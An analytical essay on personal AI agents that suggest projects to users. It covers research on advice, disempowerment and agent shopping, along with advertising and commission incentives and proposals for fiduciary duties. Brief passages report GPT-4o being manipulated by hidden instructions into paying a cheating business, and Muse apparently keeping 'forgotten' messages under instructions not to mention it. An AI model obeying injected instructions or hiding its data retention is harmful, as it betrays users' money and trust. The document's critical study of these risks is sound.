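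### Following personal advice from AI

People may take an AI system's advice even if they lack commitment to a goal it wrote for them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI system when it gave bad reasons, so people do not follow such advice blindly. One possible reason Chi and colleagues found something different is that advice often concerns a problem the person already wants to solve, whereas the model in their experiment decided what people should care about.

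In a five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a language model for advice about their relationships. The researchers randomly varied whether the model received a summary of earlier conversations, a description based on a survey or no personal information. How competent, useful and close the model seemed changed mostly with repeated use, not personalisation. Personalisation did affect how receptive people were to advice and how much they disclosed, but the effects differed between the two methods. Seeking advice from AI also affected how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice. Even a small change in that willingness could matter over years, because Mara's friends might be the ones to tell her that her agent was wrong.

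Acting on advice does not necessarily make people happier. In the month-long study reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking AI improved users' mood at first, but the boost shrank with repeated conversations and their psychosocial health did not improve. Personalisation made no difference either. People who discussed politics with the AI for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who had emotional conversations showed no benefit. People were not randomly assigned to a month of conversations or to only one, so the groups may have differed from the start. The difference between topics appeared only after repeated use, so a test of a single conversation would have missed it.

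These conversations were not about taking up a project. If an agent's advice led Mara to a string group, any gain in her well-being would probably come from the group and take months to appear.

### Handing over decisions in real conversations

In experiments, researchers give people a task, but in ordinary use people decide how much to hand over to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, had language models classify the conversations and summarize common patterns to protect users' privacy.

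They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so they mainly looked for conversations that could lead to one of these results:

- An AI system could distort beliefs by confirming a user's suspicion that relatives and government agencies are conspiring against her.
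- It could distort value judgements by pronouncing a user's partner "toxic" and telling her to leave, without asking what she wants from a relationship.
- It could distort actions by writing every message in a romance, which the user then sends word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software. An agent that suggests projects would spend much of its time on the more personal subjects.

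The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.018% of conversations, about 270 in the sample, they found signs that users had acted against their own values. Typically, someone had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret a decision may never tell the AI system.

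Users often asked for this kind of help and seldom resisted it. They gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, much as people in other studies approved of sycophancy. But ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that a user had acted against their own values, so users seem to object once they notice the harm.

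It isn't clear whether the problem is growing. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say how much of the rise came from new models, a different mix of users or a greater willingness to confide in AI.

The figures are rough. The classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers also judged each conversation separately, so someone who asked for help with one difficult message could look much like someone who had stopped making decisions months ago. And they don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to parents and doctors. The low rates count in favour of today's chatbots, which mostly wait for a question, but are weaker evidence about an agent that makes suggestions unprompted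 and then carries them out.

### Practice in choosing

Judgement about what is worth doing probably improves with practice, as other skills do. Suppose Mara takes up pottery because she expects to enjoy working quietly with her hands. After six weeks she notices that the part she looks forward to is the tea break, so she gives more weight to company when she chooses her next project. If her agent had picked pottery, she would still have learned that it didn't suit her. But without a prediction of her own to check, she would have learned less about where her predictions go wrong.

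There is little direct evidence on how motivation and judgement change when an agent sets the goals. Chi and colleagues cite research on "metacognitive laziness", in which students who use generative AI may produce better work while doing less of the planning and checking that would help them later. Sharma and colleagues describe users who return to an AI for each new romantic message without learning to write their own. Neither finding shows that people get worse at choosing projects. To test that, researchers would have to follow people for years and then see how well they chose without the agent.

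Sharma and colleagues think losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on her values. They give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, and so isn't disempowered. By that test, Mara could forget how to search for classes without much harm. Working out whether she wants to play the cello, or only likes the idea of it, is closer to the kind of skill they think a person needs to keep.

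### "The Whispering Earring"

Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012) is about a magic earring that whispers to its wearer what would be better for her to do, and is always right. It first advises her to take it off. If she keeps wearing it, it advises her on important decisions, then on things like breakfast and bedtime, and eventually on each movement of her muscles. Its wearers become successful and much loved, and none is known to have regretted following its advice. After they die, the parts of their brains used for thinking turn out to have wasted away.

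The earring in the story gives the wearer none of the usual reasons to distrust an agent, since it has nothing to sell and aims only at her happiness. Nobody regrets its advice, so it would also score perfectly on later endorsement. If something has still gone wrong, it must be that the wearer no longer makes her own choices. Sharma and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly capture this, because it concerns how well a person's beliefs, judgements and actions turn out rather than which abilities she keeps. The wearer's actions may fit her values perfectly, but it is hard to say whether she still makes value judgements of her own.

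Some people would reasonably accept the earring's bargain. Its wearers and the families who love them have good lives. Someone whose own choices have made her miserable for twenty years may care more about a better life than about practice in choosing. The wearers' atrophied brains also make the bargain look worse than the advice alone would, and nobody has shown that good advice causes similar damage in real people.

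Suppose Mara tries four new pursuits a year. If she chooses them herself, 30% suit her in the first year, and practice raises this by three percentage points a year until it reaches 60%. If her agent chooses, 60% suit her from the start, but she learns nothing about choosing while she relies on it.

| | Pursuits that suit her in the first ten years | Success rate if she then chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
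| Mara chooses for herself | 17.4 | 60% |
| Her agent chooses | 24 | 30% |

Mara misses 6.6 good pursuits while she learns to choose for herself. If she always has the agent, she avoids this loss. If the agent is taken away after ten years, she misses them then, and her twenty-year total is 41.4, the same as if she had learned at the start. On these numbers, relying on good advice only postpones the loss, and the agent's supporters have the stronger case.

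But the example assumes that Mara can learn as quickly at 55 as at 45 and that she will know when to start. Suppose instead that the agent's picks become much worse after ten years, so that only 20% suit her, and she takes five years to notice. Over those five years she would have eight fewer good pursuits than if she had learned to choose for herself, and she would still have to learn. To notice sooner, she would need some of the judgement she had stopped practising.

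## Who controls the agent, and which groups and sellers reach the person

One reason an agent's suggestions might get worse after ten years is that its maker has begun to earn money from them. Running Mara's agent costs a company money every day, and most ways of earning it back make some suggestions more profitable than others. Suppose the company takes 5% of whatever the agent buys for her, and the agent ranks three ways to spend her Wednesday mornings by this rule:

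Score = suitability for Mara + λ × the company's income in dollars

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the company's income counts.

| Option | Suitability (0–10) | Company's income | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String class in a church hall, $300 in cash | 8 | $0 | 8 | 8 |
| Volunteering at the hospital radio station | 7 | $0 | 7 | 7 |
| Online cello course, $600 by card | 6 | $30 | 6 | 9 |

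The string class ranks first when λ is zero. Once λ passes about 0.07, the $30 commission outweighs two points of suitability and the online course ranks first. Engineers may unintentionally produce the same ranking without writing λ into the software, if they test two versions of an agent and keep whichever earns more. The example is invented, and the companies do not publish how their agents weigh suggestions.

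### Advertising

In his August essay, Zuckerberg asks readers to give an agent access to their relationships and finances. He says that people who want more computing power will pay for it, but he doesn't say whether ads will also help fund the agent. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter of 2026, but the 6,542-word essay doesn't mention advertising, Facebook or Instagram, according to a word count by the marketing news site PPC Land. The words "subscription" and "profit" don't appear either. Leaving out ad funding is a serious gap, but it isn't evidence of a hidden plan, since he discussed Muse's future income with investors in October.

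Meta currently says that nothing people tell Muse will reach its ad systems, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) describes Meta's plan to use conversations with its older assistant, Meta AI, to target ads from 16 December 2025. Users could not opt out, but Meta excluded topics such as health and politics, and the plan did not initially cover the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta's privacy policy also lets it target ads using data that people share with its Mac app, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). So Mara may see ads for cellos if she asks Meta AI about hiring one, but she shouldn't if she uses Muse.

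Keeping her records away from the ad systems wouldn't stop Muse from showing ads. wallstreet:online's *Meta liefert starke Zahlen* (2026) lists advertising, subscriptions and online shopping as ways for Muse to earn more per user than Facebook or Instagram. How much more is uncertain. A Deutsche Bank analyst's forecast for Muse's revenue in 2030, quoted by The Daily Upside, ranges from $2.4 billion to $36 billion.

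OpenAI has sold ads in ChatGPT since February 2026, starting in the United States. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That post gives learning a new language as an example of a goal people use ChatGPT for, so some of these ads will appear when people are thinking about a project.

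OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the current terms. Adults on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled ad below an answer. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers and that advertisers can't see chats. It doesn't place ads near sensitive topics such as health or politics. It chooses ads based partly on the current conversation, and also on past chats and memories if the user has left personalisation on. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

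OpenAI also says that it doesn't optimise for time spent, which would remove one of the feed's main faults. But the terms can change. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. The help page now says that the order also depends on advertisers' bids. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about what people buy, to measure how well the ads work.

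A labelled ad below an answer doesn't change the answer, but an agent that sends one suggestion a week has no obvious place for a separate ad, because the suggestion is the whole message. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on Dots at OpenAI, says that every Sunday his own dot now suggests somewhere for his family to visit, without his asking. The owner of a soft-play centre would presumably pay a good deal to have the dot suggest it.

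Ahmed's example comes from Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*. OpenAI told the magazine that it doesn't use information from a person's dot to target ads, and that it wants to get the ad-free experience right before it considers how ads might appear. OpenAI offers Dots only on plans that carry no ads. But Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst Digiday interviewed, expects companies to start aiming ads at AI agents in 2027 or later.

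In February 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it would keep its Claude chatbot free of ads and advertisers' influence, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, made a weaker commitment, saying Google had no plans for ads in Gemini. Both statements were about chatbots, and neither rules out commissions.

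### Commissions, subscriptions and compute

Zuckerberg told investors that Meta may begin to take a small cut of the purchases that Muse makes, The Daily Upside reports. OpenAI isn't yet taking a cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system for Dots, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). A commission rewards a company for purchases, but the best projects may involve few of them. Hospital radio and singing with friends, for example, cost nothing. Both Muse and Dots ask the user to approve each purchase, which protects Mara from buying a cello she doesn't want but doesn't tell her about a free group that the agent left out.

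A company that charges a subscription earns the same whether she chooses the string class or the online course. Muse has a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and Meta says the free tier covers most of what people need. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that OpenAI announced a $500 monthly plan alongside Dots.

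A subscription removes the company's reason to favour particular sellers, but the company still needs Mara to renew. If the string group fills her week and its members start telling her about other things to do, she may decide she no longer needs an agent. The company therefore does best if the agent stays useful, which is mostly good, but also if she can't easily manage without it. A flat fee also gives the company a reason to limit how much computing it uses for her.

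Charging for compute reverses that incentive, because the company earns more when the agent does more. Generating an evening of serials for Mara uses far more computing than an evening at choir practice. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg proposes free versions for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want to pay for more. He argues that the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable.

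An auction measures value by what people can pay, though. If a trading firm bids $50 for an hour of computing and Mara bids $5 for the same hour to get help finding a teacher, the firm gets it, even if she would benefit more. This would matter more in a world without paid work if she lived on a fixed payment and owned no shares in the companies doing the work. Zuckerberg's free tier would limit the damage, depending on how good it is.

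### Learning which nudges work

The records also help a company that never shows them to advertisers. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* summarises an investigation by TIME, whose findings Meta did not dispute. Muse updates its profile of each user every hour and can infer goals the user hasn't stated. It also works out which prompts suit them. One of Meta's internal examples was a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm.

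Muse's instructions let agents share lessons about which kinds of nudge persuade people, as long as they remove identifying details. Meta could therefore learn how to persuade people like Mara without keeping her name. An agent might use the same lesson to help her get to a string class or to sell her a more expensive cello. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test* refers in general terms to critics who suspect that Meta's agent is its old business of engagement and ads under a new name. The current terms don't support that suspicion, but they allow Meta to move in that direction.

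Meta plans an encrypted version of Muse in which only the user holds the key, so even Meta couldn't read the data. This would protect Mara's privacy, but she still couldn't see how the agent ranks the string class, and a biased ranking rule would work just as well on encrypted records.

### What sways an agent choosing among offers

Teachers, clubs and shops used to advertise to people directly. If Mara leaves the searching to her agent, the agent has to select them before she hears about them.

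In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site and had AI models from that year, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, buy products from it. They randomly changed each product's position on the page, price, ratings, reviews and labels to test which of these affected the models' choices. The models tended to choose cheaper and better-rated products, as people do, but differed greatly in how much each factor affected their choices. All of them favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns.

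The models were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one the site endorsed. This could help Mara, since her agent may give less weight to ads she would have clicked on, but it also gives sellers a reason to look for unlabelled ways to influence the agent. Allouah and colleagues found that when another AI system made small changes to a product's description to suit the models, the same product could gain a substantial share of sales.

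*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which assistant agents representing customers talked with service agents representing competing businesses, such as restaurants and builders. A typical run had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search step gave them the right businesses to contact, but they did much worse as the market grew.

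All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimated that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Some businesses in the simulation tried to cheat with fake credentials or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these tricks, but GPT-4o could be manipulated into sending its customer's money to the cheating business.

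Neither experiment included a choir or a beginners' class, and companies have since released much stronger models. If the same tendencies carried over to projects, volunteers would be at a disadvantage. A chain of music schools can use software to answer enquiries within a second, whereas a volunteer who runs a weekly class may read her email only once a week. The chain can also rewrite its web page every week to suit the latest models. The cheapest remedy for a small group is probably a plain web page that lists the time, price, level and number of free places, which would also help human readers.

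Small groups find it harder to buy ads. OpenAI's first ads cost $60 per thousand views, and it asked some advertisers to commit at least $200,000, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?*. If one viewer in a thousand joined the string class, each new pupil would cost the teacher $60. She might accept that for a pupil who pays $300 a year, but she could not have met the minimum. OpenAI has since opened a self-service tool and says its advertisers include local businesses, so the minimum is probably no longer the main obstacle.

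Engadget reports that Amazon, Delta and United Airlines ban agents from making purchases. A person who searches only through an agent may see less of what such companies offer.

### Cheap enquiries and crowded inboxes

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) builds on Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist partly because using a market takes time and money. People have to find each other, agree on terms and check that the other side keeps its word. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could greatly reduce the time and money this takes, so that people make deals that weren't worth the trouble before. A retired cellist willing to teach two hours a month might never advertise, but her agent could find Mara's agent.

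Making enquiries easier also causes problems, because people send more of them. Suppose a teacher has six free places and used to get ten enquiries a term, nearly all of them serious. If 500 agents each write to her because their users once mentioned music, she can't tell who would turn up. She might charge for enquiries, use her own agent to filter them or stop answering. Shahidi and colleagues call this overload congestion, and also warn that sellers may find new ways to hide their true prices from agents.

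Which groups and sellers an agent mentions depends largely on who supplies it. An agent that works across many sites can compare the retired cellist with the online course, but a shop has little reason to let the agent on its own site mention the cellist or a rival shop. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that whether people gain overall is an empirical question, on which they had little evidence in 2025.

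### When agents make the same suggestion

One model can advise millions of people, while a teacher's recommendation reaches a few dozen pupils. Language models also give surprisingly similar answers to questions with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. On a broader set of open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Asking a second company's agent for a fresh idea may therefore help less than people expect.

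Other tests suggest that the problem is real but partly fixable. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that asking a model for several answers, along with the probability of each, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly.

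In the shopping experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the product chosen most often sometimes differed between models, but in some categories nearly all the demand went to a few products. This experiment is the closest anyone has come to measuring what might happen with clubs.

A personal agent has years of records about one person, so its suggestions should vary more than metaphors do. But many people who have just left work would have similar records, full of serials and messages to relatives. If their agents all looked for something sociable and creative that these people could do with their hands, many would suggest pottery. No study has measured whether personal agents converge in this way.

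Suppose a town has ten clubs. Each has 60 places and needs 20 members to stay open. Agents suggest one club to each of 600 people, and everyone applies.

| How agents suggest clubs | Pottery | Running | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Mostly the same two suggestions | 360 | 120 | 15 |
| Same two, but agents redirect people once a club is full | 60 | 60 | 60 |

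In the second row, the pottery club turns away 300 people and the running club turns away 60, while the other eight clubs close, including the choir. The choir is then gone even for people who have never used an agent. The town might adapt, because 300 people turned away from pottery are a good reason to open another studio. But that takes months, and by then an updated model might recommend something else.

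The third row shows that similar suggestions need not ruin the other clubs if agents know how many places are left. A company whose agents serve most of the town could easily collect that information, but it would then also have much influence over which clubs survive. If it sent people to the clubs that paid it, the choir might close even if the agents' suggestions were not similar.

The same reach could help people with rare interests. If one adult in 10,000 would like to play the viol, an older relative of the cello, a region of 200,000 adults has 20 such people. If one of them knows 50 others, the chance that at least one of those 50 shares the wish is about half a percent, so the 20 may never meet. A company whose agents serve 40% of adults would, on average, serve eight of the 20, enough for a small group. A company serving 10% would serve only two. The agents would still have to recognise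 the wish, which some of these people may never have mentioned to anyone.

Matching people like this conflicts with a privacy rule that most users would want. According to Business Today, Meta says Muse does not share a person's data with other users' agents. To form the viol group, the agents would have to ask each person's permission to mention her interest to strangers.

### The cost of leaving

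If Mara suspects that her agent favours whoever pays its maker, she can switch to another, but switching gets harder as its record of her life grows. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, Muse's instructions describe an hourly process that can create a page for every person in a user's life, with sections on their history, what they have in common and any unfinished business. A new agent wouldn't know that Mara has fallen out with the leader of her string group, or that she tends to give up on anything that starts before nine.

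Suppose a person's agent makes one suggestion a month and half of them suit her. Only 20% of a rival's suggestions would suit her in its first year, while it learned her tastes, and half would after that. If she switches, she can expect 2.4 good suggestions in the first year and 6 in each of the next two, which is 14.4 out of 36, or 40%. If she thinks three years ahead, her present agent could therefore slip from 50% to 40% before switching was worthwhile. Its maker could use that margin for suggestions that earn the maker money.

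The margin would shrink if she took her records with her. Muse already lets users export copies of their files, and the next section covers whether companies must allow this. If the files helped the new agent make good suggestions 40% of the time in its first year, switching would give her 16.8 good suggestions out of 36, or about 47%. Her old agent could then get worse by only about three percentage points before switching became the better choice.

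Mara can't move everything to a new agent by copying her files. The new agent might not be able to interpret notes that another company's model wrote, and she would have to reconnect her accounts and set her permissions again. She might also miss the old agent. Muse is instructed to pick up on inside jokes and memorable phrases, which makes it more pleasant to use and harder to give up. If most of the town's viol players use the old company's agent, she could also lose her best chance of finding them.

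Leaving an agent doesn't necessarily erase what it knew. Business Today reports TIME's finding that when a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message may remain, and that Muse has instructions not to draw attention to this.

Switching agents gets harder with use, so it would be easiest for Mara in her first few weeks, when she has seen only how the agent handles errands. By the time she can judge its suggestions about projects, it may hold three years of information about her life.

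## Designs and rules meant to keep the choice with the person

Most proposals for protecting Mara take effect early, because leaving an agent gets harder the longer she uses it. Some change how the agent makes suggestions, and others change who controls it or what its maker owes her. Almost none have been tested in a trial.

### Forethought's sketches

Forethought's note on tools for better decisions proposes a recommender that asks people to rate items a few days after seeing them. Few people would put up with rating everything, so the system would also interview each user occasionally to learn how data that is easier to collect, such as clicks, relates to what that user later endorses. The design addresses the gap between what people use and what they approve of.

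Forethought warns that the data may be unreliable, because people may not know what they want from what they read and watch, or may misjudge afterwards what was useful. A good system also needs a lot of data about long-term preferences, but users may not supply it until the system is good. One suggestion is to start with people who want the product badly enough to answer clumsy questions. But such people may be unusually unhappy with their habits, so their ratings might not apply to Mara.

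The other worry is that a platform funded by advertising may block an add-on that moves attention elsewhere, because the platform loses money when that happens. Forethought hopes that people will prefer the better system once they think about it. Khambatta and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because readers were slightly keener to return to the service that matched their ideals. But a few days is too short to judge a year of cello lessons, and an agent can also influence later ratings.

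Another sketch is a coach for reflection that would let the user do most of the talking, ask questions, push back where something seemed wrong, and help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. She and the coach would then agree on small experiments. For example, Mara might borrow a cello for a fortnight and talk about it afterwards. The nearest evidence is the trial of the career coach Leon, in which Leon helped people more than no coaching but hardly more than a written questionnaire. Forethought notes that the people with most to gain may be the least likely to use such a coach, because they would first have to be open to change.

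The third sketch, a "guardian angel", watches a person's messages, documents and calendar for things she is likely to regret. Depending on how serious the problem looks, it does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a gentle question or gives an explicit warning. If she has opted in, it can also alert someone she trusts. If Mara wrote an angry message to the leader of her string group at midnight, it might suggest waiting until morning.

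False alarms are a serious obstacle. Suppose Mara sends 1,000 messages a year and would regret ten of them. A detector that catches 80% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would give her 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones. She would probably switch it off. Forethought also expects people to switch off such a system unless it is very reliable. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested were poor at warning people about mistakes.

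Forethought also worries that the tool could seem paternalistic, and suggests describing it as "catching silly mistakes". That description might make people more willing to try it, but it would not help the agent decide whether giving up the cello is a mistake.

### When to stay silent, ask, inform, challenge or act

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an agent to decide how much to do. The paper uses "Combodied" for agents meant to support a person over time, not just finish tasks. Each time the agent decides, it should consider staying silent and asking a question among its possible actions.

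To choose an action, the agent first discards any that the person hasn't consented to, that is unsafe, or that would be too hard to undo given how little the agent knows. It then predicts how each remaining action would affect several outcomes, such as her well-being, her skills and her control over the decision. It keeps the outcomes separate so that a large gain in one can't hide a loss in another. It also discards an action if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one.

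Suppose the agent has noticed Mara's search for cello hire. With invented scores out of 10, its options might look like this:

| Action | Allowed? | Expected benefit | Mara's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Ask who the cello was for | Yes | 4 | 9 |
| Tell her about the Wednesday class | Yes | 5 | 8 |
| Challenge her to give up serials and join | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Book a lesson | No, she hasn't agreed | | |

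The agent rules out challenging Mara because telling her about the class would bring the same benefit and leave her more control. It can still stay silent, ask her the question or tell her about the class, and it must choose among these using a rule that she has approved. If she has said that she likes to be asked first, the agent asks. A year later, a challenge might be an option if she had badly wanted to perform in a concert and then skipped three rehearsals.

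This would address both nagging and flattery, but only if the predictions are good. Ding and colleagues accept that a person's past reactions aren't enough to show what an agent's help achieved. Mara may have practised more in the weeks with reminders because she was already keen. They suggest careful trials within one person's life, which could mean sending reminders in randomly chosen weeks. They propose a framework but don't test an agent that follows it. The framework would also let an agent learn from wearable sensors, speech and video, so a system meant to protect Mara's control could end up watching her very closely.

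### Asking before proposing, and helping less over time

An agent could ask Mara what she would like more of before it names any activity. This addresses a problem Chi and colleagues found, that people were less committed to their goals when a model wrote them. The evidence for asking first is indirect, since nobody has compared an agent that asks first with one that proposes first over the life of a project.

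Asking Mara what she wants has limits, because she can't request a kind of music she has never heard. The agent could start with an open question, then offer several different things to try, and let her put the goal into words. It would also have to avoid leading questions, such as "Would you like to do something more creative than watching television?"

Agents could also help less as people become more capable. In Mara's first term, her agent might find the teacher and plan her practice. In the second, it could ask for her plan and comment on it, and by the third she might choose a summer course herself. Ding and colleagues propose measuring what users can do afterwards without the agent and whether they need less support over time.

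Research on schoolwork suggests that the kind of help matters. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than students who had no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers mostly avoided this harm. The trial didn't test gradually withdrawing help, and choosing a pastime differs from solving an equation, but the results support giving Mara questions and hints when she could make the choice herself.

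The maker of a subscription agent has little reason to teach its customers to manage without it. A fixed timetable for withdrawing help could also hurt people who need lasting help, such as someone whose memory is failing. A better rule might be to withdraw help only with skills the person wants to keep, and to test the result by switching the agent off for a few weeks.

### Reviews and second opinions

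None of this reveals an option that the agent never mentions, but a scheduled review could. Every three months, the agent might show Mara what it has suggested, what it has left out and why, and a random sample of other activities nearby. If there are 200 activities that it has never suggested, and each review shows 20 of them without repeats, the string class has a 40% chance of appearing within a year and is certain to appear within two and a half years.

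No trial has shown that people would read such a list. The agent also runs the review, so it can't include a group it has no record of, and the agent's maker could write dull descriptions of anything that earns no commission.

A second agent from another maker would be a more independent check. Suppose each agent overlooks a suitable class 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook it only 9% of the time. If the second agent overlooks 60% of the classes the first one missed, that rises to 18%. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the rate may be closer to 18%, but that would still be a large improvement on one agent's 30%.

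If Mara doesn't want to give two companies the record of her life, she could show the second agent only the first agent's suggestions and a short description of herself, and ask what is missing. The second agent would have less information about her, which might help, because its suggestions would depend less on her viewing history.

### Agents that answer to their users

Second opinions help less if every large agent serves a company with something to sell. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes representatives, such as lawyers, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who deal with both sides. It describes today's platforms as go-betweens that also serve their own interests. It argues that, by default, the first successful agents would belong to existing platforms or to companies that want to become platforms, and Meta's Muse fits that prediction.

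They want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which would represent only their users and run on the users' own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Mara's agent would then have no obligations to the teachers and sellers it compared. It could also combine several social-media feeds, or set up a group chat for people who use different messaging services, which would make it easier to stop using any one company's services.

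Kapoor and colleagues think this needs public access to computing power and capable open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. An agent built on a closed model depends on a company that may change its plans. They also call for shared technical standards and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking outside agents. Agents would carry credentials showing who is responsible for them, and clearing houses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.

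Proponents of building AI agents as advocates for their users take several objections seriously. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI agent is loyal. A company that builds advocates may later be tempted to build a platform. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and many people will prefer a big company's agent for convenience. Proponents reply that it is worth moving as far towards advocates as feasible, and that agents can weaken the network effects that defeated earlier efforts.

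But they go too far in calling advocates a "pareto improvement", a change that benefits some people and harms nobody. They say that a decentralised system would be riskier, and a person whose independent agent falls for a scam would be worse off. An advocate that learned from Mara's viewing would also still offer her serials.

### Duties modelled on those of trustees

Another approach leaves the agent with its maker but treats the maker as a fiduciary, with duties like those of a trustee who manages someone else's money. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers of AI assistants can owe their users fiduciary duties.

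Developers control things that matter greatly to users, who come to rely on them and can't check what they do. This isn't enough by itself, because an employer also has a lot of control over people's lives without being a fiduciary. What makes the difference, on Lange's account, is that the developer designs the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and so invites her to rely on it. He thinks that a general assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal information. The developer then has four duties:

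- Loyalty means not putting its own interests, or a third party's, above the user's.
- Care means using informed judgement, which includes looking for harms that she can't see herself.
- Good faith means changing the agent only for purposes that fit the relationship she has invested in.
- Candour means telling her what she needs to know to protect herself, including when the agent changes.

Loyalty is the most demanding of these for a company that earns commissions. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from breaks her duty even if the investment does well. Likewise, a company with a stake in the online cello course has a conflict of interest even if the course is Mara's best option. It should eliminate the conflict if it can, perhaps by giving up the commission. If it can't, it must keep it from influencing the agent by separating the staff who design the agent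 from those responsible for revenue and letting outsiders review their decisions. If that fails too, it must stop the activity.

A subscription wouldn't remove every conflict, because Lange sees one in customer retention measures too. To care for its users, a developer could look across thousands of them for signs that people gradually stop seeing friends, but Lange acknowledges that it would have to watch them more closely.

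*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. If a company gives an agent secret instructions that conflict with its user's, the agent may fall short of the loyalty that the law expects of a human agent. Erickson (2026) writes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to its users. He suggests that an agent could state a conflict at the top of its message and refuse to advise when the conflict is too harmful.

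Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

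The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. They argue that the platforms' business has a built-in conflict of interest, that the duties would be hard to enforce, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger measures. Lange replies that his proposal covers only long-term assistants and would add to regulation, not replace it. This answers the last objection better than the first, because a company that sells an assistant to millions of people could also have a conflict of interest.

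### Portable records and local agents

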